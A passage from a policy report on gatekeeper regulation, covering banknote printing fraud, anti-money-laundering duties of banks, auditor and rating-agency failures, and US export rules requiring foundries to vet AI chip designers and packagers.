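Waterlow's penalty came to £697,416 with costs. The firm lost so much business that its reputation never really recovered. Its board had removed Sir William as chairman in 1927.

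### An approved producer and an authorised order

Waterlow was the bank's real printer, with the right plates, paper and skills, and it might well have passed the kind of accreditation that the ECB now requires. A printer's security and quality change slowly, so an inspection can remain informative for a year or more. But approving a printer does not establish that a customer has authority to place an order. That authority has to be checked separately for each order.

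Accreditation could still have helped indirectly. An inspector who asked how Waterlow confirmed its orders would have learned that the chairman could accept an order alone, based on papers the customer had brought. A rule that a second director must confirm each order with the bank, using an address from the firm's own files, would probably have ended the fraud in December 1924. A chip foundry has a similar problem when a customer lies about who will receive the chips.

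Inspecting the notes was little use because inspectors compare a suspect note with a genuine one, and Reis's notes matched. The bank examined a suspicious note and accepted it as genuine. Its staff learned to tell the two printings apart only after they knew there were two and the printer had explained the difference.

The bank's records were a better test. Reis held back 90,000 notes because he believed the bank, despite its poor record-keeping, would spot serial numbers it had never issued. Even a complete register is weaker against duplicates, since each number looks valid until someone finds two notes that share it. The most conclusive evidence was the count of 715,577 notes from an issue of 600,000, but the bank had to recall the entire issue to get it.

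### Project S-Print

INTERPOL now runs Project S-Print, a scheme for checking orders. It grew out of two resolutions quoted in a profile by Keesing Technologies. The 1987 resolution warned about the second-hand market in intaglio presses, which print the raised lines on banknotes. The 2002 resolution recommended that printers and makers of banknote paper verify each order with the issuing institution, or with INTERPOL through its national bureaus.

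A member company contacts INTERPOL when an unfamiliar customer places a suspicious order. INTERPOL passes the details to its bureau in the customer's country, and the police there find out whether the customer is legitimate. If not, the company suspends the sale. INTERPOL's *Project S-Print* (2016) reported more than 25 member businesses and described the project as a supplement to their own checks. It also advised companies to keep full records, verify new customers through independent sources and refuse a sale when in doubt.

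The 2002 resolution covers every order, while the procedure that Keesing Technologies describes starts only when the company is suspicious. Sir William was not suspicious, and he had explanations ready for everything that worried Romer. Checking whether a customer is a legitimate company is also easier than checking whether a central bank wants the notes. Only the central bank can confirm that it wants them, so the resolution's first suggestion, to ask the issuer, is the more important one.

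INTERPOL attributes the project to "audacious cases" in which criminals obtained security materials and complete banknotes under false pretences, but its project page does not name the cases. A fraud in Bahrain in 1998, four years before the second resolution, fits the description. Men posing as representatives of the Bahrain Monetary Agency ordered 20-dinar notes from Ciccone Calcografica, an Argentine security printer, according to *Kingdom of Bahrain*, a currency museum's account. Deposits of the notes attracted the agency's attention, and *Illegal Issue*, a collector's page, reports that they differed from the authorised printing in several details. Numista, a collectors' catalogue, lists both Ciccone and the British firm De La Rue as printers of the note, so De La Rue presumably printed the originals. Examining the notes could expose the fraud because Ciccone, though a real security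 printer, did not have the original plates.

Verifying orders protects only suppliers who want to obey the rules. In 2019 Paul Stanfield, then INTERPOL's director for organised and emerging crime, said his main concern was that criminals could co-opt unscrupulous makers of holograms and watermarked paper. Such a firm would have no reason to report a suspicious order, so an authority would need inspections and stock counts, like those in the ECB's scheme, to catch the firm.

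## Banks, auditors and rating agencies as gatekeepers in finance

Project S-Print depends on printers that want to refuse a bad order. In finance, governments also penalise firms that fail to stop or report a client's wrongdoing. These firms are gatekeepers, private firms that can stop a client's misconduct by refusing to serve or vouch for that client. Banks can refuse an account or report a payment. Auditors and credit rating agencies can refuse to endorse a company's accounts or its debts.

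A bank's customers pay for loans and transfers, and the bank treats vetting customers as a cost, whereas an auditor's client pays for the audit itself.

### When gatekeepers can stop misconduct

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. It is usually simpler to punish the wrongdoer, so he asked when it makes sense to threaten someone else as well. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes his four conditions, which amount to the following:

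1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters the wrongdoers themselves.
2. Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to stop it.
3. They can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whoever else they could turn to.
4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

The third condition is often the hardest to meet. After Enschedé turned Karel Marang away, Marang went to Waterlow. A refusal stops a wrongdoer only if the other suppliers refuse too. This is a good argument for licensing, because an authority that can shut firms out of the market can make all of them apply the same test.

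Kraakman also took into account the burden on innocent customers. He distinguished several gatekeeper roles. A bouncer turns away people who fail a simple test. A whistleblower tells the authorities about suspected misconduct. A chaperone has a long relationship with the client and can monitor and influence what it does. Banks act as bouncers when they open an account and as whistleblowers afterwards, while an auditor has the access of a chaperone.

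Some gatekeepers may do their job honestly without the threat of legal penalties. In *Understanding Enron* (2002), Coffee described auditors, securities analysts and lawyers as "reputational intermediaries", who pledge their reputations to vouch for information. A large audit firm has thousands of clients, and the fee from any one of them is small compared with what the firm would lose if investors stopped trusting its audits. Investors who cannot examine a company themselves therefore have some reason to trust its auditor.

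The argument holds only while the expected loss from a false endorsement exceeds the gain. If G is the gain, p the chance of exposure and L the loss of future business, a firm that cares only about profit will endorse falsely whenever G > p × L. Partnoy, in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001), complained that legal scholars had largely ignored this calculation. He also asked why people who doubt that reputation keeps companies honest should expect it to keep those companies' auditors honest.

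Even an honest auditor can be deceived, just as Waterlow was. Partnoy cites Aurora Foods, whose managers allegedly fooled PricewaterhouseCoopers by disabling its accounting software and creating a second set of books.

### What a bank has to do

A bank needs a licence before it can take deposits. Supervisors examine its capital, its business plan, and the people who will own and run it. The capital test does little to stop a rich criminal, and Reis's bank passed it easily.

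An operating US bank has duties to the authorities, and Congress has repeatedly added to these duties since the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Judge and Kashyap (2024) trace their growth in *Anti-Money Laundering*. In practice, banks carry out these duties in five steps.

1. Identify the customer. The bank collects a name, address, date of birth and identity number, and checks them against documents or databases. Banks had staunchly resisted duties to look into their customers until Congress imposed them after the attacks of 11 September 2001.
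2. Trace the owners. Under a 2016 rule, a bank that opens an account for a company must identify anyone who owns at least 25% of it and one person who controls it. The bank may generally rely on what the company tells it. Congress later ordered a national register of owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to it.
3. Assess the risk. The bank works out what the customer wants the account for and what activity to expect.
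4. Watch the transactions. Software flags payments that do not fit the pattern, and staff review them. The bank must also report cash transactions above $10,000. Congress set that threshold in 1970 and has never raised it; had it kept pace with prices, it would now exceed $80,000.
5. Report suspicions. The bank sends a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. It may not tell the customer, and the law protects it from being sued over the report.

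The first three steps are the know-your-customer checks that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 to extend to cloud companies (Allison and Triolo, *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, 2024).

Closer scrutiny of banks gave launderers a reason to go elsewhere. In 1994 Congress required all money services businesses, such as money transmitters, to register with FinCEN. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, supervises them, but Judge and Kashyap cite reports that its supervision is far from effective. Other routes have stayed open longer. The US failed to bring its own lawyers and real estate professionals into the system, even though it pressed poorer countries to adopt complex controls, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025). Kraakman's third condition therefore fails for many launderers, because they have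 alternatives to a well-run bank.

### How much criminal money the system stops

Estimates of the share of criminal money that authorities recover are all very low. Judge and Kashyap cite a 2011 United Nations figure of 0.2%. Europol's *Does crime still pay* estimated that EU authorities froze 2.2% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and ultimately confiscated 1.1%. The EU confiscation rate was still below 2% when justice ministers discussed it in January 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%*.

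In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), Ronald Pol put the money intercepted under anti-money-laundering rules at about $3 billion a year out of $3 trillion, and the cost of compliance at more than $300 billion. He warned in *Anti-money laundering* (2020) that the data were poorly validated and his findings could not be definitive.

Estimates of the amount of criminal money are largely guesswork. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) cites a United Nations estimate that between $800 billion and $2 trillion is laundered each year. Dividing Pol's $3 billion by those figures gives 0.38% and 0.15%, so the choice of estimate alone can more than double the rate.

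A recovery rate is also a poor measure of what banks do, because the police may never follow up a payment that a bank reports promptly, or a court may decline to confiscate the money. The rate doesn't measure deterrence either. Judge and Kashyap point out that a very effective system would seize little because there would be little to seize, and that an ineffective one could seize large sums and still miss most of the money.

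A better test would be whether laundering has become harder or more expensive. Nazzari and Reuter's *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (2025) reviewed the evidence and found no sign of either, though it did find that the system helps police build cases against criminal enterprises.

Surveys of investigators support that second finding. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed staff at the six agencies that use the bank reports most, and 72% said they had used them in existing investigations. The IRS reported in 2023 that over 83% of the criminal investigations it recommended for prosecution had a main suspect with a related filing. That doesn't show the filings were useful in all those cases, because they include routine reports of large cash transactions, which investigators may not have needed. Still, this evidence suggests that banks have been more useful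 for reporting suspicious customers than for turning them away.

### TD Bank

In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to launder money and related offences. *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), a Justice Department announcement published by the IRS, describes how the bank's controls failed.

The bank's senior executives would not let the budget grow from year to year, a policy they called the "flat cost paradigm". The bank postponed or cancelled improvements to its monitoring, and it chose to exclude most cheques and all domestic automated clearing house transfers from automated monitoring. As a result, 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024.

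Most of the unmonitored transactions were presumably ordinary payments. FinCEN found about $1.5 billion of suspicious transactions that the bank had failed to report, or roughly one dollar for every 12,000 that went unmonitored. Nobody can be sure how much more a working system would have flagged.

Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023. One of them, which processed over $470 million, brought cash to the counter and gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000, or about 12 cents for every $1,000 processed. In another scheme, five employees helped issue dozens of cash cards, which the launderers used to withdraw money in Colombia.

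TD Bank had customer records, a monitoring programme and staff to run it, and the Justice Department said that parts of the programme had "appeared adequate on paper". The bank's regulators and internal auditors repeatedly raised weaknesses in the programme, but the monitoring barely changed from 2014 to 2022. FinCEN had already fined the bank $37.5 million in 2013 for failing to report suspicious transactions connected with a Florida Ponzi scheme, but the fine had little effect.

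The 2024 penalties came to $3.1 billion, according to Fortune (2024). Regulators also capped the bank's assets and appointed outside monitors, but they let it keep its licence. Closing a bank of that size would have hurt millions of customers who had done nothing wrong. An asset cap hurts the owners by limiting growth but doesn't affect existing accounts, so it is a more credible threat against a large supplier than revoking its licence.

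TD Bank was an extreme case of a common failure. Virtually every large US and western European bank has paid a fine for money laundering violations, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's summary of Nazzari and Reuter. The research Nazzari and Reuter reviewed found that the fines had either no effect on banks' share prices or a slightly positive one, perhaps because a settlement ends the uncertainty. If investors are as unconcerned as this suggests, the loss of reputation that should keep a bank careful is small, and nearly all the deterrence has to come from the fine.

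### Over-reporting and refused customers

Fines can also lead to defensive reporting, where firms file reports mainly to protect themselves from penalties. US banks and other firms filed just over 60,000 suspicious activity reports in 1996 and 3.6 million in 2022. Some of the increase comes from new reporting duties on businesses other than banks. Judge and Kashyap say one cannot tell from the data how much of the rest is defensive and how much reflects more fraud or better detection.

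Banks have an incentive to report defensively. A bank may be fined for failing to report a criminal but normally faces no penalty for reporting an innocent customer. Suppose a report costs $500 to prepare and the fine for a missed one is $5 million. Reporting is then cheaper whenever the chance of being fined for not reporting is above 1 in 10,000. The bank will therefore report many payments it believes are legitimate, and investigators have to search through all of them for the few that matter.

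Banks also avoid risk by refusing whole classes of customer, which the industry calls "de-risking". If a money transfer business brings in $2,000 a year and properly checking it costs $3,000, the bank loses money even if the business is honest. Refusing all such businesses avoids the cost of the checks. Peter Reuter gave two examples in Maryland Today's *Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist*: a Russian student whose bank closes the account because money arrives from home, and a Somali refugee who cannot send money to his family. Whole countries can suffer too. South Sudan, for example, has had difficulty obtaining international finance.

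Banks often give no reason for closing an account, so customers have little chance to correct a mistake. Maryland Today describes a retiree whose bank closed her account after someone used her identity to deposit a $10,000 cheque. No other bank in the state would take her, and she needed a lawyer and 16 months to clear her name. Licensed suppliers can do serious harm by refusing customers something as important as a bank account, so a scheme that punishes suppliers for accepting bad customers also needs to let customers appeal against refusals.

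The usual remedy is a "risk-based approach", in which banks check high-risk customers closely and spend less on the rest. This is the approach recommended by the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets the international standards. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed rules along these lines. Banks would have more discretion over where to direct their effort, and regulators would take enforcement action only over systemic or serious failures, after consulting FinCEN.

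This should reduce defensive reporting, because a bank would have less to fear from failing to report one suspicious payment. It would not have protected TD Bank, whose failures were systemic. The proposal also aims to judge banks by outcomes, but it is unclear what those would be. The Government Accountability Office found that US agencies do not collect the information needed to tell whether their efforts against illicit finance work. The Financial Action Task Force's own study of many countries found that strong compliance did not necessarily reduce crime, according to The Regulatory Review.

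### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest audit firms when its client Enron, a Houston energy company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Enron had used partnerships run by its finance chief to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. A month before the bankruptcy, Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by almost $600 million, in accounts that Andersen had approved every year.

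Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. The total was under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. Coffee's theory implies that the firm should have been willing to lose the client, since it had far more to lose from a scandal.

The theory treats the firm as a single decision-maker, but the career of the partner in charge of the Enron account depended on the fee, and most of the damage from a scandal would fall on colleagues elsewhere. The conflict had also grown worse during the 1990s, because consulting gave audit firms more to gain from keeping a client happy (raising G) and a 1995 law made it harder for investors to sue them (lowering the legal part of L). Nvidia faces a related conflict when it vets the partners that sell its chips, because they bring it revenue.

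Nobody independent was checking the auditors closely. The large firms reviewed one another, and Deloitte gave Andersen a clean report shortly after Enron collapsed.

Andersen employees shredded Enron documents as an investigation approached, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The firm stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury incorrect instructions, but by then the firm had lost its clients and almost all its staff.

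The collapse showed that a large gatekeeper can lose its whole business, but it also made it harder to threaten another firm with the same outcome, because only four firms were left that could audit the biggest companies. When KPMG admitted in 2005 to selling fraudulent tax shelters, prosecutors accepted $456 million and deferred the charges. Many observers thought the prosecutors feared reducing the four firms to three.

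### US audit oversight since 2002

Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. The act also moved the job of hiring the auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors, though the company still pays the auditor.

The act also created a licensing system. A firm that audits companies listed in the US must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Inspectors choose a sample of audits and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion.

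The PCAOB found serious shortcomings in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024; for the four largest firms, the rates were 26% and 20%. These figures overstate the problem in the market as a whole, because inspectors pick difficult audits and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct. But they do mean that, more than twenty years after inspections began, a registered auditor's signature is weaker assurance than an investor might suppose.

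Some governments refused to let PCAOB inspectors examine audit firms in their countries. In 2016, Phillip Lamoreaux studied whether inspection improves audits by comparing foreign auditors that were open to inspection with those that were not. Those open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The countries may have differed in other ways, but this comparison is better evidence than a trend over time.

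Inspections can also be corrupted. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with the help of people it had hired from the board and one who still worked there. KPMG staff reviewed some of those audits again before the inspectors arrived. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, fined the firm $50 million in 2019. The European Central Bank's unannounced visits to printing works protect against this kind of advance preparation, provided that the dates do not leak.

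*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) examines a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels that gatekeepers such as auditors should, like banks, report suspicions about their clients to a regulator, and receive immunity in return. An auditor could then report a suspicion without proof, before its ties to the client had grown too strong.

Tuch supports the idea but thinks the immunity is hard to get right. A gatekeeper with broad immunity can stop looking once it has filed a report. If the immunity is narrow, the report may later count against the gatekeeper as proof that it knew of the danger. Another problem is that auditors might report almost everything, as the experience of banks suggests.

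Partnoy proposes instead that a gatekeeper pay a fixed share, for example 10%, of whatever its client had to pay for securities fraud, however careful the gatekeeper had been. Waterlow's duty to the Banco de Portugal was similarly strict. Partnoy's rule would save courts from having to judge whether a gatekeeper had been careful enough, but honest firms would sometimes pay for frauds they could not have found.

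### Rating agencies and mortgage securities

A credit rating agency gives an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. The three largest, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, earn most of their fees from the borrowers they rate. All three rated Enron as a safe investment until four days before its bankruptcy. Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors, had downgraded it to junk about a month earlier.

The mortgage crisis was a much larger failure. Banks had pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the payments in slices. The junior slices took the first losses, so the senior slices could earn the top rating, triple-A, even if many borrowers were risky. Banks then pooled junior slices from different deals and divided the payments again, which produced new triple-A securities.

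Those second-round ratings depended on the junior slices not failing together. Suppose each slice absorbs losses between 5% and 10% of its own mortgage pool. If a few pools lose 10%, their slices are wiped out but the senior investors are unharmed. If house prices fall nationwide and every pool loses 10%, all the slices are wiped out and the triple-A security built from them is worthless.

Moody's gave triple-A ratings to almost 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that received the rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Moody's cut 73% of them to junk.

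The client-pays conflict was part of the cause. Moody's revenue from rating such products rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006, or 44% of the company's total that year. A small number of banks brought most of the deals, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. But the agencies' models also assumed that house prices would not fall sharply nationwide, and many investors who earned no fees from the ratings believed the same. The two explanations are hard to separate because an agency with a more pessimistic model would have lost business.

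Partnoy had identified another cause several years before the crisis. Regulators had written ratings into their rules, for instance by letting banks and insurers hold less capital against highly rated bonds. He called this a "regulatory license", a valuable right that regulators create when they rely on a certifier. A bond issuer needs the rating to satisfy the rules even if nobody finds it informative. The agency can therefore keep selling ratings after its reputation has suffered, so L shrinks and false endorsement becomes more attractive.

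In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act ordered federal agencies to remove their references to credit ratings. It also directed the SEC to consider having someone other than the issuer choose the rating agency for complex securities, but the SEC never adopted such a system. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's paid $864 million in 2017 to settle claims over their ratings, and both kept their official registration.

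Issuers still pay for most ratings, and the same three agencies account for more than 90% of those outstanding in the US. Many investment funds also have their own rules about what ratings a security must have before they can buy it, and Congress did not change those rules.

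## The US list of approved AI chip designers and packagers

A chip foundry, like an auditor, relies heavily on what its client tells it. US export controls on AI chips depend mainly on a chip's speed, which the designer knows better than anyone. A designer that wants a controlled chip for a forbidden customer can therefore tell the foundry that the chip is slower than it is.

The foundry receives the design file, so it could try to check the chip's performance. BIS (2025), explaining its rule on approved designers and packagers, considered this unreliable. Contracts may forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's confidential files, and even a foundry allowed to do so will find it hard to work out a chip's performance from them. If the foundry hands over unpackaged dies (the separate pieces of silicon cut from a wafer), it also can't see the final product. Another firm can then build the dies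 into a much faster package than the one the customer described.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. According to Reuters, the die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with links to the cryptocurrency-mining company Bitmain. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei.

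Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips to the design that Sophgo ordered, and that most of them probably went to Huawei. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay a penalty of $1 billion or more.

Like Waterlow in 1925, TSMC was a genuine producer filling an order for someone it would have refused had it known. But Sophgo was a real chip company with its own products, so TSMC would have learned little by confirming that Sophgo existed.

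Earlier BIS guidance, from October 2023, required a foundry to investigate if its chip was going into a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the controlled speed. The guidance did not flag those chips, so a dishonest customer could order one just under the limit.

In January 2025 BIS added Sophgo and 15 other companies to the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. It listed 14 of the 16 under China and two under Singapore. BIS issued the rule on designers and packagers in the same month.

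### The presumption

US export rules give every controlled item a classification number. Number 3A090.a covers the fastest data centre chips, mainly those with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. An H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold.

Before 2025, a foundry could generally accept a customer's statement that its chip fell below the threshold, unless something looked wrong. The January 2025 rule added Note 1 to 3A090.a, which requires a foundry or packager that wants to export an "applicable advanced logic integrated circuit" to presume that the circuit is a controlled data centre chip, whatever the customer says.

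The definition of an applicable chip covers any logic chip that is made on a 16/14-nanometre or finer process or has non-planar transistors, which stand up from the surface of the silicon. Many processors for phones, cars and network equipment meet this definition. The rule therefore depends on ways to rebut the presumption, two of which use a transistor count.

BIS chose the manufacturing process and the transistor count because firms other than the designer can verify both. The foundry knows its own process, and it can establish the count together with the packager. The count is an approximation:

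approximated transistor count = transistors that the process can fit per mm² × area of the die in mm²

If a process can fit 90 million transistors in a square millimetre, a 300 mm² die counts as having 27 billion transistors, even if the designer has left part of it empty. Calculating this doesn't require the design file. For a finished package, the firm adds up the counts of the dies inside.

### Three ways to rebut it

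Under the January 2025 rule, a foundry or packager could overcome the presumption in any of three ways:

1. The designer is "approved", meaning that BIS has put it on a published list, or "authorised", a looser status described below.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the finished package is below the transistor limit.
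3. A packager on a second BIS list does the packaging and makes the same attestation.

The embargoed group has 22 members, including China, Russia and Iran, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

The limit is 30 billion transistors. It stays at that level for packages with high-bandwidth memory, but for packages without it, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. BIS's explanation gives no figure for 2028, when the 35 billion limit presumably still applies. The increases leave room for ordinary chips to gain transistors.

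Export controls still apply to an approved designer's chips. Nvidia, for example, is on the list, and its data centre chips are controlled. Approval means that BIS trusts Nvidia to state a chip's TPP correctly, so the foundry may rely on Nvidia's figure.

The second and third routes need less trust, because a firm that has assembled a package cannot easily be deceived about how many dies it contains. The firm could still lie, and it usually earns its fee from the customer whose chips it is counting, which is the conflict of interest that Enron's auditor had. The limit restricts what an honest packager can let through by mistake, since BIS considers a package below the limit very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip.

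### The first lists

The first list of approved designers had 33 names. All but seven were American companies or the American arms of foreign ones. They included Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Intel, the large cloud companies Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, and defence contractors such as Raytheon and L3Harris. The other seven were Infineon, MediaTek, Mitsubishi, Nokia, NXP, Realtek and Sony. The list included the AI chip start-up Cerebras but not its rival Groq.

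The list of packagers had 24 names, among them TSMC, Samsung, Amkor and ASE. Intel and IBM were on both lists.

The End-User Review Committee, on which several US agencies sit, decides who joins or leaves. It considers:

- whether the firm has kept to appropriate end uses and obeyed US export controls
- whether officials should visit its sites before approval
- whether it can guard against the misuse and diversion of computing resources
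- its relationships with US and foreign companies
- the export controls of the country where it has its headquarters

A company cannot apply if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an embargoed country. BIS reasoned that such a company might come under heavy pressure to give a foundry false information. Applicants must also have designed or packaged chips already, or have credible plans to do so.

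These criteria concern diversion and whether a firm tells the truth about its chips, but not the safety of the models trained on them. If export rules permit the sale, an approved designer may sell to a developer that does no safety testing.

The vetting is also much lighter than the ECB's accreditation of banknote printers. BIS itself picked the first packagers from companies already doing this work, then vetted them using open sources and other information available to the government. Site visits are optional, whereas the ECB normally inspects each printing works every year. The ECB approves each site separately, but BIS's list of designers has an entry for "Mitsubishi Group", a family of separate companies.

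Approval has no fixed term. Firms must promptly report any material change in the information they gave BIS, and BIS can revise, suspend or revoke a listing. The US lists of approved designers and packagers are both public, so any foundry can look up a customer. In that respect, the US scheme serves outsiders better than the ECB's.

### Authorised designers and the foundry's reports

BIS could not vet every chip designer in January 2025, so it created the "authorised" status for those it had not yet examined. To qualify, a designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or a partner country (the term used here for countries in two groups, most of which belong to international export control regimes). Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent may be located in Macau or an embargoed country, and the designer must agree to supply information for reports to BIS.

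Every quarter, the foundry reports the designer's name, address and contact person, along with each type of controlled or presumed-controlled chip it sold and the quantity. BIS put this duty on foundries because only a few can make such chips, and they serve far more designers.

The foundry must also complete a KYC form. Its questions cover the designer's legitimacy as a business, whether the designer or any other party appears on a US screening list, and whether the deal has suspicious features, such as a freight forwarder named as the final destination or a customer who seems to be paying too much. If the foundry answers "yes" to any question and cannot explain why, it must investigate further before proceeding.

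This is the weakest part of the scheme. An authorised designer can overcome the presumption for a chip of any size, even though no official has vetted the designer. A front company in a partner country that hid its Chinese owner well would only have to pass the foundry's own checks. BIS might not learn of the sale for months, because a foundry that shipped chips on 1 May would not have to report them until 31 August.

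BIS argued that companies in these countries are less likely to misstate what they are ordering because their governments share the US interest in preventing diversion. It also wanted most trade to continue without licences, and the vast majority of foundries' revenue comes from these countries. The status was meant to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, a designer would have to apply for approval to remain authorised, and would lose the status 180 days after applying.

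### One order from an unlisted designer

Larkmere Vision is a fictional company with headquarters in Singapore and no foreign parent. It designs a processor for security cameras and asks a foundry in Taiwan to make it on a 7-nanometre process. The die is the 300 mm² one from the example above, so it counts as having 27 billion transistors.

Under the January 2025 rule, the foundry would have checked the manufacturing process first. Because 7 nanometres is finer than 16/14 nanometres, it would have had to presume the chip was for data centres. Larkmere was not on the approved list. It could not be authorised either, since Singapore is not a partner country.

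The remaining option was for the foundry to package the chip in Taiwan. The foundry could then count the chip's 27 billion transistors, attest that the total was below 30 billion and export it as an ordinary chip. An approved packager could have done the same.

Small changes to the order would have altered the result:

| Change to the order | Result under the January 2025 rule |
|---|---|
| Larkmere chooses a cheaper packager that is not on the list | The presumption stands, because nobody whom BIS trusts can attest to the count |
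| Larkmere puts two dies in each package | The count is 54 billion and the presumption stands, even if the product is slow |
| Larkmere enlarges the die to 32 billion transistors, without high-bandwidth memory | The presumption stands in 2026, but the foundry could rebut it in 2027 |

Whenever the presumption still applied, Larkmere could apply to become an approved designer, or the foundry could treat the chip as controlled and seek a licence if the destination required one.

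Suppose Larkmere was really buying for a company in China. Under these rules, it could still have obtained the camera chips, but only in finished packages below the limit. It could not have collected bare dies from the foundry and had an unlisted firm combine them with high-bandwidth memory. As a Chinese company, Sophgo would have faced the same restriction, so the rule addresses the kind of deception that TSMC apparently suffered.

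### A weakened rule and a postponed deadline

The presumption matters only if a controlled chip needs a licence. In January 2025, BIS had just issued a second rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips going to any country. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the two rules as working together.

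In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and it later clarified that some older controls remained in effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that companies were unsure which parts of the framework still applied. If a foundry could not rebut the presumption, its chip was still controlled, but the foundry presumably needed no licence in practice to send it to a country such as France. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a member of the US House of Representatives called on the government to enforce the due diligence rule.

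Six days before the April 2026 deadline for unvetted designers, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to 31 December 2026. BIS said companies needed more time to apply and it needed more time to process their applications. It expected the extension to produce 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers. The 75 requests may include some to change or remove a listing, so an approval rate can't be calculated from these figures.

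The 180-day limit puts the risk of delay on the applicant. A Dutch designer that applies on 31 December 2026 will lose its authorised status at the end of June 2027 if BIS has not decided by then, even if the company has done nothing wrong.

### The November 2026 changes

BIS published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 19 November 2026, and it took effect the same day. It deals mainly with data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. The document also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and made two changes for foundries and packagers.

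The first change gives some designers fewer ways to rebut the presumption, and they can no longer use the transistor count to do so. It applies to designers that are located, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil or any country in three groups that US rules treat as higher-risk.

| Way to rebut the presumption | January 2025 | Since 19 November 2026 |
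|---|---|---|
| Approved designer | Open | Open |
| Authorised designer | Open to designers in partner countries | Still open, but after 31 December 2026 only for 180 days from an application |
| Foundry packages the chip and attests | Open whoever the designer is | Closed for designers from the countries above |
| Approved packager attests | Open whoever the designer is | Closed for designers from the countries above |

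The second change restores a worldwide licence requirement, this time based on the designer. A foundry or packager needs a licence to send a 3A090.a chip to or within any foreign country if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised.

Larkmere's order would now fail because the company is in Singapore. The foundry's count of 27 billion transistors no longer rebuts the presumption, so the foundry would generally need a licence to send a camera chip from Taiwan, even to a buyer in Japan. Larkmere can avoid this only by becoming an approved designer. A company in Munich with an identical chip could still rely on the transistor count.

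National Law Review advises foundries to screen their customers again for location and ultimate parent, because either can make a customer ineligible. A designer with an office in Malaysia and a parent in Japan therefore needs closer screening than its nationality would suggest.

Israeli chip designers cannot be authorised because Israel is not one of the partner countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that such designers will face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. A German designer that BIS has not vetted can keep working with its foundry while BIS considers its application. An Israeli designer gets no such period, and its foundry needs a licence for each chip classed under 3A090.a, even if the buyer is in a friendly country.

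Requiring a licence for data centre chips from unvetted designers closes an obvious gap, but removing the transistor count for designers in five more countries is harder to justify, since BIS had said that packages below the limit were very unlikely to be advanced AI chips. BIS may worry that buyers could combine many smaller chips, or that packagers could attest falsely. The Korean news article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes the purpose of the changes as stopping Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through paper companies in third countries.

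### Independent testing for sales to China

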